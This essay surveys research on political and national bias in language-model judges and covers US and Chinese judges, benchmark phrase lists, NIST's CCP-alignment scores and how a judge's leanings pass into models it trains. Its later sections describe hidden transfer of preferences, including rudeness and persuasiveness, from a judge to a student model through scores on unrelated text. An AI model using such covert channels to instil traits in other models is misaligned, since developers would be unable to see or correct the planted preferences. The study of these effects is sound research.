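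The researchers then swapped the country labels, attributing the American account to China and the Chinese account to the United States. Three of the models often rejected both accounts: GPT-4o-mini in 42.9% of answers, Qwen in 66.7% and Llama in 76.2%. The researchers suggest the swap may have confused the models. The rejections could also reflect the effect Germani and Spitale describe, in which a model marks down a text because the view is unexpected from its supposed source.

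Instructions had very uneven effects. When asked to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes, GPT-4o-mini preferred the American account 83.3% of the time, slightly more than before. The patriot instruction, which told the models outright to answer from the Chinese perspective, raised its choice of the Chinese account from 19.0% to 95.2% and brought all four models within about seven points of one another. Those two short sentences in the prompt outweighed every difference that training had produced, but the result is better evidence of how obediently the models follow instructions than of their politics.

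It isn't clear which account these models would have chosen without the two neutral options. When they took a side, Qwen favoured the American account 59% of the time and Llama 55%. But each share is based on only 22 answers, and the models might have split differently on the questions where they chose neither account.

### American and Chinese judges of the same images

Lee and colleagues had three American judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three Chinese judges (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen-3-VL-Flash) rate the same 626 generated images as the human raters, from 1 to 5. Half the images showed American food, clothing and buildings, and the other half showed Chinese counterparts. The images included a celebratory meal from each country, for example, and the judges rated how good the meal looked.

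This study is about culture and taste, not politics. Its two reference pools have only five people each, all aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures. Their ratings are a reasonable basis for comparing judges, but they are poor evidence of what Americans or Chinese people think in general.

Because the two pools' evaluations were almost unrelated (r = −0.12), a judge could not match both closely. The researchers measured which pool it matched better:

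$$\text{tilt} = \text{average error against American ratings} - \text{average error against Chinese ratings}$$

Across all the judges and prompts, the average error was 1.37 points against the American ratings and 1.03 against the Chinese ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives a tilt of +0.34, where a positive tilt means the judges were closer to the Chinese raters. The tilt came entirely from the Chinese images, on which the judges were off by 1.83 points from the American raters and 0.94 from the Chinese raters. On American images, they were slightly closer to the American raters.

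Much of the judges' apparent preference for Chinese taste, even among the American models, arises because they rarely give low scores. Only 6% to 16% of the judges' ratings, depending on the model, were a 1 or a 2. Suppose the American raters give a convenience-store meal a 1 and the Chinese raters give it a 4. A judge that rarely goes below 3 might give it a 3, which is closer to the Chinese rating even if the judge has no preference for Chinese taste.

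The direction of the tilt therefore depends on which images the researchers chose. They picked many images because the two pools of raters were likely to disagree about them, and the Chinese raters gave higher scores on most of these. If the researchers had picked more images that Americans liked and Chinese raters didn't, the same mild judge could have seemed to side with the Americans. On average, the judges rated American images only 0.16 points higher than the other half of the collection, while American raters rated them 2.20 points higher and Chinese raters 0.85 points lower.

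The judges' origin made a small difference. After accounting for the image and the prompt, American judges had a tilt 0.096 points lower than Chinese judges, putting them slightly closer to the American raters. The images explained 57% of the variation in tilt, while the judges' origin explained very little.

On Chinese images, the gap between the two groups of judges was 0.30 points, about three times that average. The American judges were off by 1.74 points from the American raters and 1.00 from the Chinese raters, a tilt of 0.74 toward the Chinese raters. The Chinese judges were off by 1.92 and 0.88, a tilt of 1.04.

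The origin effect also disappeared when the researchers used correlation instead of average error (p = 0.52). Correlation ignores constant gaps in scores, so this suggests that American and Chinese judges differed more in how high they scored than in which images they preferred. Only a difference in preference would change the winner of a comparison. The test for the origin effect treats the six models as fixed, so it can indicate whether the result would hold for other images of this kind, but not whether it would hold for three different models from each country.

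### Personas and examples

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could make a judge adopt one pool's taste. Some prompts told the judge to respond as a typical American or Chinese person, and others added details such as age and favourite social media. These personas usually moved ratings in the expected direction. Their effects were around half a point, larger than the effect of origin. When the judge rated images under the persona that matched the images' culture, its average error fell from 1.09 to 0.81.

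Even with the American persona, most judges scored Chinese images closer to the Chinese raters' scores than to the American raters'. Only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint between the two groups, and only slightly. On food images that the American raters had scored at 2 or below, judges using even the most effective American persona gave a 1 or a 2 in only 22% to 27% of ratings.

The researchers then gave the judges five example images with human ratings, one for each score from 1 to 5, which should have made low scores more likely. But the share of 1s and 2s on Chinese images stayed at or slightly below its original 12.7%, and the share of 5s rose by four to seven percentage points. The judges' scores also moved further from those of the American raters. The results were almost the same whether Americans or Chinese people had supplied the example ratings.

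These results don't necessarily conflict with the near-total success of the patriot instruction, because the two tasks are quite different. A model acting as a Chinese patriot only has to recognise which of two accounts is China's. A model acting as an American has to estimate how much a typical American would dislike a particular dish, and then use a part of the scale it normally avoids. Political judging could resemble either task. A judge may only need to recognise the answer that follows Beijing's line, which is fairly easy, or it may need to predict which of two careful answers most Taiwanese people would prefer, which is harder.

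### Leniency, family and order

Two judges can differ for reasons unrelated to their countries. In *OPOR-Bench* (2025), a study of automatically written reports on online public opinion, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same reports a higher average score (4.02) than GPT-4o did (3.62). A general difference in leniency explains this gap more simply than national sympathy does, though a reader might have assumed sympathy if the reports had been about China. Differences in leniency have little effect when each judge only compares answers instead of scoring them.

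A preference for related models is harder to rule out. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models: Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma from the United States, and Alibaba's Qwen and 01.AI's Yi from China. Judges from each family compared answers to 194 ordinary prompts. No judge was given its own answers, but each was given answers from a model of a different size in the same family.

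The obvious check is whether a Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers to everyone else's. It did, by 16 percentage points. But Qwen's answers were also the strongest in the study, and the other judges liked them too. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges:

$$\text{family lift} = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

Here P(j, f) is the average share of support that judge j gave to family f's answers when comparing them with others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other three judges gave them 0.544 on average, so the lift was 0.076, less than half the original figure. Yi's answers were the weakest, and its judge had seemed to show no favouritism, but after the correction its lift was also 0.076.

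All four families showed a lift, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Familiarity may partly explain this, because text from a judge's own family was much more predictable to it. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, though the researchers do not claim that familiarity caused the effect.

Such a preference could easily be mistaken for national loyalty. If DeepSeek's judge ranks DeepSeek's answer about Taiwan first, the reason might be the answer's politics, its quality or its familiar wording. A Yi judge's ratings of Qwen's answers would be more informative, since Yi and Qwen come from the same country but different developers. The family lift doesn't isolate that case, because it compares each family's own judge with the other three together.

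The order of the answers had an even larger effect. The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. When the researchers reversed the order, the judges named a different winner in 55.4% of pairs, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. If a test shows each pair only once, a judge with this bias will seem to favour the country whose answer usually comes first. It will also disagree often with a judge that lacks the bias, even if both come from the same country. A 60% disagreement rate between an American and a Chinese judge on contested comparisons would therefore suggest an effect of nationality only if two American judges disagreed less often on the same comparisons.

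## When the judge decides what counts as biased

To call an answer biased, a researcher needs a zero point, the score that an unbiased answer would get. In most studies of national bias, a model grades the answers, so that model helps set the zero point. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, for instance, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for Chinese-state propaganda. An answer that resembles what GPT-4o would write is likely to get a low propaganda rating, and other American models probably write many such answers. Such a test can show that Chinese models differ from American ones, but not how far either group is from neutral, because a scale that runs from no Chinese propaganda to a lot of it can't measure a lean towards Washington. Having each model rate its own answers, as Buyl and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem, because each model then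 sets its own zero point.

A simple model shows which comparisons survive a misplaced zero. Suppose the score that judge j gives text i is the text's real position, x, plus a constant error of the judge's own, b:

$$s_{ij} = x_i + b_j$$

A judge that makes the same error on two texts can still rank them correctly, even if both scores are too high, because the error cancels when a researcher subtracts one score from the other. When two judges score the same text, their scores differ by b₁ − b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are their errors. This difference is zero if the errors are the same, so comparing the judges won't reveal an error they share. Finding it requires testing them on a text whose position is already known.

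### A benchmark that fails answers on single phrases

Some graders are only lists of phrases, so it is easy to inspect what they count as unbiased. If a model fails any of the first ten questions in the Taiwan Sovereignty Benchmark, the benchmark sets its total score to zero and rates it "not suitable for deployment in Taiwan". An answer fails if it contains a forbidden phrase, unless it also contains an approved attribution such as "Beijing claims". Ko, whose earlier benchmark was derived from this one, criticises the rules of both.

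Some of the rules favour one side of political disputes within Taiwan. The list forbids "Taiwan Province", although the ROC's constitution still provides for a Taiwan Provincial Government (the scorer exempts that full name as historical). It also forbids "one China" without quotation marks, though the ROC's official statement of 1992 used that term to mean the ROC itself. Other phrases trigger human review, including the formula on which President Ma Ying-jeou based his policy towards Beijing between 2008 and 2016. An answer that uses a former Taiwanese government's terms could therefore look like PRC messaging.

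Ko ran both benchmarks' lists on 1,152 answers from Alibaba's Qwen, NVIDIA's Bolt and edited versions of each that refuse less often. Exactly half of the answers, 576, failed one list or the other. For the original Qwen the rules worked as intended, since 206 of its 211 failed answers stated the PRC's position as fact. But 64 of the original Bolt's 89 failed answers attributed the claim to the PRC or denied it. Across all the models, 16 answers failed only because of a sentence such as "Taiwan is not part of the PRC", which contains a forbidden phrase.

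One answer failed only because the list of exceptions includes "the Chinese government claims" but not the same phrase with a one-character connecting word in the middle. That answer alone would have disqualified Bolt in Traditional Chinese, where it scored +0.58 on Ko's separate scale from −1 (the PRC's position) to +1 (the ROC's). Under the ten-question rule, all four models would have scored zero in Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English, so the benchmark could not have distinguished the model closest to the ROC's position from the one closest to the PRC's.

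Most of these errors are mechanical. Only three answers used a forbidden term in the ROC's own sense, and none contained a listed phrase for declining to take sides, so the more political rules hardly affected the results. A language model would probably be better than a phrase list at telling a denial from an assertion. Ko had an AI assistant sort the failed answers, then re-read them without a second rater. Even a more accurate judge would need a standard to compare answers against. For factual questions, Ko proposes the ROC's constitution, but concedes that it isn't neutral.

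### Grading against a government's talking points

*U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (Pakistan Today, July 2025) reported on an official memo about tests by the U.S. State and Commerce Departments. Officials were putting a standard set of questions to Chinese models, in Chinese and English, to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's talking points. President Trump's AI Action Plan, published that month, called for such evaluations, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*.

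The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then tested DeepSeek's models. NIST said they echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. The American models were three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 matched the party's talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones.

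NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines a "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model aligns with when it answers a question. Kimi, a Chinese model, scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. NIST's summary leaves the details of the grading to the earlier DeepSeek report. Whether a person or a model graded the answers, the list of talking points had already determined what could count against the model being tested.

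How fair that is depends on which talking points are on the list. A model ought to reject a talking point that misstates a documented event, so 0% is the right target there. But Beijing's claim to Taiwan is contested, and aiming for 0% on it means taking the other side's position. There is also no equivalent score for American talking points, so a model that repeated all of them could still get 0%. NIST's chart labels higher scores as "more censored", although the score counts agreement, so a model that argued for Beijing's position openly and at length would appear heavily censored.

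Ratios such as "four times as many" are especially sensitive to which statements count as talking points. If a list has 100 talking points, and a Chinese model repeats 12 while an American model repeats 3, the Chinese model repeats four times as many. If the list then gains ten official statements so bland that both models accept them all, the scores become 22 out of 110 and 13 out of 110, or 20% and 11.8%. The ratio falls to 1.7, although neither model has changed. NIST warns that its Kimi scores are not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, because it expanded both the question set and the list of flagged narratives between the two.

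Ozerov's study for Vals AI at least states its standpoint, since it defines a pro-China lean partly by what a Western liberal democrat would consider positive. A reader who rejects that standpoint can still use the results to compare models.

### Replacing an American judge with a Chinese one

An obvious way to check a judge is to have a model from another country rescore the same answers. Guey and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their main judge, even though it was also one of the 11 models being tested and the most pro-American of them. A Chinese model then rescored the answers. Agreement between the two judges was 97.9%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.886, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. The average difference between their scores was only 0.027 points on a scale from −2 to +2.

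That is strong agreement, but the task was easy. Most models picked one of the four options, so a program could score 92% of the responses without a judge. The judges saw only the 1,505 free-text answers. The options included no neutral choice, yet 7.0% of all responses were classed as neutral or refused, so most of the free-text answers must have taken no side. Two judges from different countries can agree on how to class "I can't take a position on this" even if their politics differ.

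The swap also has little bearing on the study's central result, that Mistral was neutral and Qwen leaned towards China. Only one of the 3,584 responses behind that result needed a judge, so a biased judge could hardly have changed it.

Guey and colleagues also had a person label 150 answers, deliberately over-representing those on which the judges disagreed. GPT-4o-mini matched the person on 82.7% of the answers and put 4.7% on the opposite side from the person. The other mismatches were about how strong a stance was or whether there was one. A judge's score of zero matters most at the line between a neutral answer and a mild stance, which the researchers say needs more checking by people.

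*Poli-Bias* measures bias as departure from equal treatment. Each tested model answers the same question twice, with the countries' roles reversed. In one version, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians; in the other, Ukrainian forces kill 106 Russians. Claude Opus 4.5 then scores how differently the model treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. Claude has to decide only whether the two answers apply the same standard, not who is right about the war.

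*Poli-Bias* counts it as unequal treatment when a model rejects the premise for only one of the two countries in a pair, though the model may be correcting what it takes to be an error. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22.3% of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension, for example by calling one version of the events false or disputing that one side was a state. Without those pairs, its score falls from 4.96 to 3.27.

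GLM-4.7, the Chinese judge, found more bias than Claude did in every model, by 1.52 to 2.17 points. But the two judges ranked the seven models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.93) and supported the same conclusion in 19 of 21 statistical comparisons. Both also found that bias increased most in the three Chinese models when a scenario named real adversaries instead of fictional or friendly countries. With Claude as judge, the increase was 1.32 to 2.12 points for the Chinese models and at most 0.88 for the others. With GLM-4.7, it was 1.02 to 2.17 points for the Chinese models and at most 0.69 for the others. This is some of the better evidence that a Chinese judge can report unfavourably on Chinese models, although it concerns a single judge, from a different family than the models it graded.

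The researchers also measured each judge's baseline score. They changed only the opening line of a prompt, from "Consider the following scenario" to "Please consider the following scenario", and had the judges compare the responses to the two versions. Each country kept its role, so any score above zero must come from ordinary variation between two long answers, or from the judge counting that variation as bias.

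| Judge | Opening line reworded | Countries swapped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.54 | 3.78 | 1.24 |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.94 | 5.56 | 1.62 |

On these items, the judges' raw scores for swapped countries were 1.78 points apart, but only 0.38 points apart after subtracting each judge's own baseline. Most of the disagreement came from differences in the judges' baselines, not from the countries.

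Two master's students scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts, and their scores fell between the two judges'. On each of the five dimensions, Claude scored about 0.3 points lower than the students and GLM-4.7 about 0.5 points higher. The students agreed with each other (kappa 0.75) much more than either judge agreed with them (0.50 for Claude and 0.33 for GLM-4.7). But the researchers had chosen half of the pairs because the judges disagreed about them. On the other half, which they drew at random, the judges' agreement with the students was closer to the students' agreement with each other (0.69 for Claude and 0.66 for GLM-4.7, against 0.81 between the students).

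All of these checks compared descriptive verdicts. Claude and GLM-4.7 could agree that one answer describes a Chinese blockade more gently than another, but disagree about which deserves the higher reward. High agreement on descriptions therefore supports using either judge to measure bias, but gives little support for using either to train a model.

### Hiding the countries' names

A second judge can share the first one's biases, so *Poli-Bias* also tested whether its judges' verdicts depended on knowing which countries were involved. The researchers replaced the country names in 1,050 pairs of responses with "Country X" and "Country Y", and removed mentions of capitals, leaders and nationalities, along with other clues. When they replaced only the names, GLM-4.7 could still identify both countries in almost half of the pairs. When they also removed the other clues, GLM-4.7 and Claude could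 each do so in about 10%.

Hiding the countries' names hardly changed how much bias the judges found. Claude's scores fell by 0.25 points out of 15 for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for fictional countries, where hiding the names should make no difference. The remaining 0.20 points or so depended on the countries' identities. For GLM-4.7, the equivalent figure was 0.13.

Claude's verdicts on which country a model favoured were less stable. The table covers four of the countries the researchers highlight and shows how often each was the favoured side, excluding pairs that favoured neither country.

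| Country | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 79% | 54% |
| Israel | 78% | 50% |
| South Korea | 84% | 65% |
| Ukraine | 82% | 72% |

For 11 of the 24 countries, hiding the names moved this share closer to an even split. A researcher who saw only the first column could report that the tested models strongly favour the United States and Israel, when part of that pattern came from the judge knowing which countries were involved. An expectation that models favour these countries may have biased Claude's verdicts. Or the names may have helped Claude interpret the responses correctly, in which case hiding them removed useful information. The researchers say their design can't separate the two explanations, and the samples are small, with 19 to 38 usable verdicts for each pair of rival countries.

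A judge's verdicts can change with its prompt. In the full set of scenarios about China and Taiwan, Claude found 106 pairs that favoured China, 96 that favoured Taiwan and 57 that favoured neither. When the researchers had Claude judge the same answers from the tested models using a prompt that asked only which country came out ahead, the overall result switched to favour Taiwan. Replacing an American judge with a Chinese one would not have revealed this effect.

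### Three judges with the same wrong zero

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, chose three American judges that they expected to disagree. In their early tests, Grok 4.1 had been the most right-wing model, GPT-4.1 mini the most left-wing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly central. The judges scored eight models' responses to 20 role-played dilemmas, on subjects such as the minimum wage and police cameras, using a scale from −100 (entirely right-wing) to +100 (entirely left-wing). They nonetheless agreed closely, with kappas between 0.84 and 0.91.

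The researchers then gave the judges three texts with known positions, as the simple model at the start of this section calls for. The left-leaning text averaged +50.1, the right-leaning text −62.3 and the balanced text +15.5. A balanced text should score near 0, or at least near −6.1, the midpoint between the other two. This one was 34.6 points from the left-leaning text and 77.8 from the right-leaning one. The judges also agreed most closely on this misplaced text, with a standard deviation of 1.59, compared with 7.76 for the left-leaning text and 10.57 for the right-leaning one.

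Khetan and Khetan conclude that current judges don't treat neutrality as the centre. But the scoring rules may be as much to blame as the judges. Each judge rated ten traits from 0 to 20. The researchers subtracted 10 from each rating, multiplied the result by a weight and added up the ten products. Positive weights count as left-wing and negative ones as right-wing. "Nuanced pragmatism", a tendency to balance competing values, has a weight of +0.875. "Moral certainty", which means showing little sense of ambiguity, has a weight of −1. A balanced text will almost inevitably score high on the first and low on the second. If it gets 18 for pragmatism, 4 for certainty and a neutral 10 for everything else, its total is:

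$$0.875 \times (18 - 10) + (-1) \times (4 - 10) = 7 + 6 = +13$$

These ratings are invented, but they show that a judge with no political lean could score a balanced text close to the +15.5 that the researchers observed. A Chinese or French judge using the same rules would probably make the same mistake, and the agreement between judges would look even more impressive because they came from more countries.

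A shift of this size changes what the benchmark appears to show. Seven of the eight models had average scores between +24.8 and +38.6, which looks like a marked left-wing lean. Measured from the balanced text, their averages fall to between +9.3 and +23.1. Grok's average of −7.8 was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so on the published scale it is the only neutral model. Measured from the balanced text, its average is −23.3, about as far to the right as the most left-wing model's is to the left. The order of the models stays the same. The correction is rough because it relies on a single balanced text and the models were playing roles.

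Whether a control text of this kind counts as balanced also depends on who decides. American researchers can probably agree on a balanced answer about the minimum wage. For Taiwan, a natural candidate would be an answer that says only that the island's status is contested, but the Taiwan Sovereignty Benchmark flags that answer as false balance.

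## Does a judge's political leaning reach the model it trains?

A judge whose political neutral point is off-center can mislead a researcher who uses it to measure bias. If a developer uses the same judge for training, its leaning could also pass to the new model in two ways. In the open route, the judge gives higher scores to answers to political questions that match its leaning, so the student (the model in training) learns to give more of them. In the hidden route, the judge scores text unrelated to politics, such as lists of numbers, and the student still picks up one of the judge's preferences from the scores.

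A developer could narrow the open route by reading the judge's verdicts on political questions or leaving those questions out. Neither precaution would close the hidden route, because the text would look harmless. Researchers have demonstrated both routes in small experiments, but never with a national leaning. The political experiment used the opinions of American Democrats and Republicans, and the experiments on unrelated text mostly used preferences for particular animals.

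### From a small lead to a habit

Reinforcement learning usually balances two aims. It raises the judge's scores, and it applies a penalty that keeps the student close to where it started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the model that strikes this balance perfectly:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)\,e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

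Here π is the probability that the student gives answer y to prompt x, r is the judge's score, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Dividing the formula for answer A by the formula for answer B removes Z and leaves the odds between them:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta (r_A - r_B)}$$

Suppose a student model is equally likely to call Taiwan an inalienable part of China or a self-governing state, and the judge scores the first answer 0.2 points higher. If β is 5, the student will give the first answer 73% of the time after training. If β is 20, it will do so 98% of the time. A slight preference in the judge can therefore make the student give the same answer almost every time if the developer trains hard enough.

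The same formula also limits the judge's influence, because training multiplies the odds that already exist. With β at 20, an answer the student would have given once in a million attempts becomes about 55 times more likely, which is still only once in 18,000. Real training only approximates the formula, but a judge that scores the student's own answers can't reward one the student never writes.

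Experiments on other biases suggest that models absorb the biases their raters share. *BA-DPO* (2026) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The annotators' preferences favoured certain race-coded or gender-coded attributes. Ordinary DPO moved models from near balance to between 0.96 and 0.99 on the study's measure of this bias. Reweighting groups of annotators removed only 4% to 18% of the shift, because the method relies on disagreement between groups and these groups shared the bias.

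### Copies of one model trained on opposite feedback

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct political test in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They trained two identical copies of a model, each on feedback from a different political audience. The questions came from OpinionQA, a dataset based on American surveys by the Pew Research Center that records how Democrats and Republicans answered.

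The researchers picked the 500 training questions on which the parties differed most. The model answered each question eight times and had to choose one of the survey's options each time. Fifty simulated users then judged the answers. Simulated Democrats preferred an answer with the option most popular among real Democrats and rejected one with the least popular option. Simulated Republicans did the same based on the opinions of real Republicans. The researchers used DPO to train two copies of the model, one with users who were 90% Democratic and the other with users who were 90% Republican.

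The feedback was therefore partisan, not national, and it came from survey data instead of a judge model. The experiment tests how training on politically lopsided feedback affects a model, but it can't show whether any real judge produces feedback that lopsided.

After training, both copies answered 160 questions that neither had trained on. The table shows how often their answers differed, averaged over five complete repetitions.

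| Model | Developer's country | Parameters | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | China | 1.5 billion | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS | United States | 20 billion | 20.6% |
| Mistral | France | 7 billion | 12.1% |

In all 15 repetitions, the copy with the Democratic audience chose answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. For any one model, chance alone would produce this result in all five repetitions about 3% of the time. The study includes only one model from each country and the models differ in size, so it can't show whether a student model's country of origin affects how easily feedback changes its answers.

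Two copies can also give different answers without being far apart politically. To measure the direction, Törnberg and colleagues took the share of Democrats who chose an option minus the share of Republicans who did, and compared this margin for the two copies' answers:

$$\text{political gap} = \text{average of } \left[m(a_{\text{Dem}}) - m(a_{\text{Rep}})\right], \qquad m(a) = s_D(a) - s_R(a)$$

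If one copy picks an option chosen by 60% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans, its margin is +0.25. If the other picks an option chosen by 35% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans, its margin is −0.25, and the gap on that question is 0.50.

The actual gaps were much smaller. In a side experiment with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, the copies gave different answers to 31.9% of the questions, and the average gap across all questions was 0.057. Identical answers have a gap of zero, so the average was about 0.18 (0.057 ÷ 0.319) on the questions where the copies differed. The feedback moved the copies' answers in partisan directions, but not reliably, and some answers moved the opposite way.

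The main experiment had no pairs of copies trained on the same kind of audience, so random variation in training may account for part of the 40.9%. In the side experiment, both small Qwen copies learned from simulated users drawn from the whole population, and they still disagreed on 3.8% of questions. That figure comes from a single run, but it suggests that chance explains only a small part of the 40.9%.

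The intensity of training may matter as much as the strength of the feedback's political leaning. With one pass through the data instead of two, and updates a third of the size, the copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. In the side experiment, increasing the feedback from 10 to 50 simulated users per question, on the same questions, raised the share of different answers from 20.6% to 32.9%.

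The researchers also checked whether political feedback on one subject changes answers on another. They removed one of four areas, such as economic policy, from the training questions and then tested the copies only on that area. The Qwen copies still differed on about 40% of the questions and kept roughly two-thirds or more of their political gap. Mistral showed a stable effect mainly on economic and welfare questions, and the direction of GPT-OSS's changes varied with the subject and the prompt. If national leanings spread the way political ones did in Qwen, a developer that left Taiwan out of the training questions could still change the model's answers about Taiwan. The evidence on foreign policy is thin, though, because the test had only eight questions on it.

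These results may overstate what would happen with real judges. When the two parties favour different answers, preferences drawn from the two audiences will conflict 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Judges from different countries might conflict far less often, and in the image study by Lee and colleagues, the judges' origin made only a small difference. The training set also contained only divisive political questions, which would be rare in an ordinary training set.

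The results may understate the risk in one respect. A crowd that is 90% Democratic still supplies some Republican preferences, but a judge model that always prefers Beijing's wording on Taiwan would supply no opposing examples.

Small differences between models could also grow over time. Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly chose among four models according to political closeness, while each model adapted to its own users. These differences grew when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. The premise that users choose models by politics comes from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Users might divide more sharply by country than by party, since some services operate mainly in one national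 market, but the simulation didn't cover this.

### What a reward model keeps from its base

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, and it may keep some of that model's preferences even after it is trained on ratings. Christian and colleagues looked for these inherited preferences in ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible one-word answers by the score each reward model gave them. They compared two groups of words from a dictionary that psychologists had validated. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships.

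The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. An earlier comparison looked at two reward models with the same developer and preference data but different base models. The Llama-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based one to versions of "Love".

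Reward models already in use differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. When the researchers varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to bring the two models close together.

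Even that may not always be enough. Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's preferences too.

The same contrast between Llama and Gemma appeared in the word probabilities of their pretrained versions, before any instruction training. Bladon and Bent, however, found that Qwen's strong preference for China appeared only after post-training. These results can both be true because favoring words about freedom or love is a much more general trait than favoring one country in a dispute.

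Llama and Gemma are both American, so the main result compares model families, not countries. An exploratory extension added a Chinese base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. The reward model built on it favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its preference didn't fade during training, and it still differed from the Llama-based model at the largest amount of data tested.

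The data don't support a contrast between Chinese community and American individualism. Gemma, an American model, falls between Llama and Qwen, and one Chinese model can't represent a country. The extension also used only one question to track training. Most importantly, scoring the word "Love" above "Freedom" is not a position on Taiwan, taxes or anything else that people vote on. The study shows that identical preference data can produce different judges, but not whether political preferences persist in the same way.

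### Preferences that travel through unrelated text

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested the hidden route by training two small students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, to write lists of invented words or numbers. In the main experiment, the judge was a copy of the student's starting model, changed only to give it a favourite animal, either by fine-tuning or through an instruction such as "You love elephants." The rules barred the student from writing the animal's name.

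For each prompt, the student wrote eight lists, and training moved it towards the lists the judge scored highest. The researchers then trained a second student from the same starting weights under a judge with a different favourite animal. After 80 training steps, they measured how likely each student was to name one animal rather than the other as its favourite. Comparing the two students removed most of the changes that any judge would have caused.

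The judge scored each list by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to that list, not by writing a grade, so more predictable lists scored higher. This helps explain how a preference could pass from the judge to the student. A judge prompted with an animal's name assigned slightly higher probability to invented words that shared letters with the name, and to lists of either large or small numbers, depending on the animal. Rewarding those lists sometimes also made the student more likely to produce the name.

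The experiment covered 48 combinations of two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers excluded two combinations because the student produced too few valid lists. They found transfer in 17 of the remaining 46, using a threshold designed to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the positive results.

The effects were small. A typical value on the study's scale, 0.035, means that the two students' odds of choosing one animal over the other differed by a factor of about 1.07. If one student were evenly split between elephants and tigers, the other would favour elephants by about 52 to 48. The researchers also sampled actual answers in 12 cells. The students' choices changed in two, and neither change was convincing after correction for multiple tests.

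There is good evidence that the judge's scores caused the transfer. In two cells, Kim and Choi split the scores into a part that both judges shared and a part on which they differed. Students trained on the shared part alone changed as much overall as those trained on the full scores, but they did not pick up the animal preference.

The researchers then swapped the judges, so that a judge based on Qwen, a Chinese model, scored the Llama student, and a judge based on Llama, an American model, scored the Qwen student. No cell met the threshold. Larger judges, with eight billion parameters, also failed in all 16 combinations tested, even when they came from the student's own family. The effect therefore seems to depend on the judge and the student being nearly the same model, rather than on their sharing a national origin. The other judges also had the animal preference, but it raised the scores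 of different lists, and those lists did not move the student in the same direction.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found some transfer from preference labels alone when the judge and the student were copies of the same Qwen model.

Kim and Choi also tested traits that a developer would want to avoid, by telling judges that they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive. Transfer appeared at some point in seven of 12 cells. It remained at the end of training in six, but in two of those the student had moved away from the judge's trait. The student's implied choices changed by no more than about one percentage point.

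Transfer sometimes occurred even when the judge wasn't told that it loved the animal. The researchers retrained six of the experiment's animal cells with different instructions. Telling the judge that it loved the animal produced transfer in five cells, telling it that it hated the animal did so in three, and telling it only that it had read about the animal did so in two. An equivalent political effect might therefore depend on both which country the judge's prompt mentions and what the judge thinks of that country.

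The hidden route looks like a weak explanation for national differences between models. It has produced tiny effects in very small models, and only when the judge was almost identical to the student. Many judges also return only a letter or a number from 1 to 9, which gives much less information about how they assess a text than an exact probability does. The exception is a developer that uses a model to judge itself, since the judge and student are then almost identical.

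### Developers' own models as judges

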